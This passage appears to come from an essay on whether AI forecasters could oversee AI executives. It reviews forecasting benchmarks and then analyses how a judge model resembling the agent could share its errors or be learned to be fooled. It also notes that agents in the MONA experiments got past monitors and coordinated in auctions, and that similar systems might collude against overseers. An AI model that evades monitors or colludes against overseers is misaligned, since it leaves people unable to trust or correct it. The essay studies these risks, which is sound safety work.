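AI forecasters have become about as accurate as professional forecasters on questions that resolve within months. FutureEval is a series of contests between people and AI programs, or bots, on the forecasting site Metaculus. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

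Four of the ten professional forecasters beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. An overseer would therefore have to choose forecasters by their records. That is possible for questions that resolve within a few months, but no current system has a record of ten-year forecasts.

The contest questions are also much easier to check than an AI executive's decisions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. These questions test whether a forecaster can predict what will happen, but not whether it can estimate what a decision would change. FutureSearch's own benchmark, in which AI systems use a fixed collection of web pages to forecast 2,386 questions with known answers, has the same limit. A tie with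 professionals also does not show that either side is accurate enough. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record on easy questions means little, so testers can only compare forecasters with one another.

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute states its main result in the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But forecasters receive a prediction market price with some of the questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price. None had beaten it by more than chance would explain after so many tests, although the superforecasters and one AI system came close.

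If AI forecasters do well partly because they start from a market price, their scores overstate how well they would do without a market. If an overseer used them because nobody would trade a ten-year contract, there would be no market price to give them.

### When the judge resembles the agent

The AI forecaster and the AI executive could easily be versions of the same model, or be trained on much the same data. They would then tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI executive proposes 100 bad projects that it believes are good. An independent forecaster that is wrong one time in ten would approve 10 of them. If the forecaster shared the executive's mistake in 70 cases and was wrong one time in ten in the rest, it would approve 73, and training on those approvals would reinforce the executive's errors.

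A model can still be a useful judge of a similar model when checking an action is easier than choosing it. In *MONA*'s experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash was both the agent and the model that scored the programming tests and monitored the loan summaries. When a reader asked whether the overseer might as well choose the actions itself, the reply was that the agents' true performance had improved during training. This evidence is weaker for the programming task, because the researchers had told the agent to start as a bad programmer but had not told the judge to judge badly.

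In the loan task, only ordinary training gave the agent a reason to get past the monitor. But an AI executive rewarded directly on a forecaster's score would have a reason to mislead the forecaster at every step.

A fixed judge is also easier to learn to fool than a market. If it overvalues a phrase in a proposal, it will do so every time, and training can reinforce that phrase thousands of times. Traders who overpay for the phrase lose money once the truth is known, so they have a reason to stop. Developers could use project results to correct the judge, but for ten-year projects those results would arrive too late. If they updated it on the next share price instead, its approval would depend on outcomes that the AI executive could influence. Maresca's simulated traders all ran on one model, but they still gained or lost money in the experiment depending on whether they were right.

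Two similar systems might also cooperate against the overseer, as Arun feared a forecaster might do with its later versions. The evidence so far is inconclusive. The MONA researchers had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, where both could gain by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to coordinate, some of them open, and earned higher rewards when they succeeded. But they always went back to competing, perhaps because the researchers had difficulty training two agents at once.

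An AI forecaster can, however, give reasons for its estimate, which a market can't. FutureSearch publishes a written rationale with each forecast. An overseer could ask the forecaster to list every way a project might reach its profit target and mark the ones the board wouldn't accept. This would help with the middle zone that worried Filan, provided the forecaster disclosed the improper methods it found. Using a model from another developer, and rewarding it for reporting flaws that the board can confirm, should make disclosure more likely.

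A similar model can't replace information that the AI executive doesn't have or doesn't pass on. An AI forecaster that reads only public sources and the executive's own reports would miss the kind of bad news that Google's employees revealed through their bets. The overseer would have to let employees, customers and suppliers send information directly to the forecaster, and keep the AI executive from reading or filtering it.
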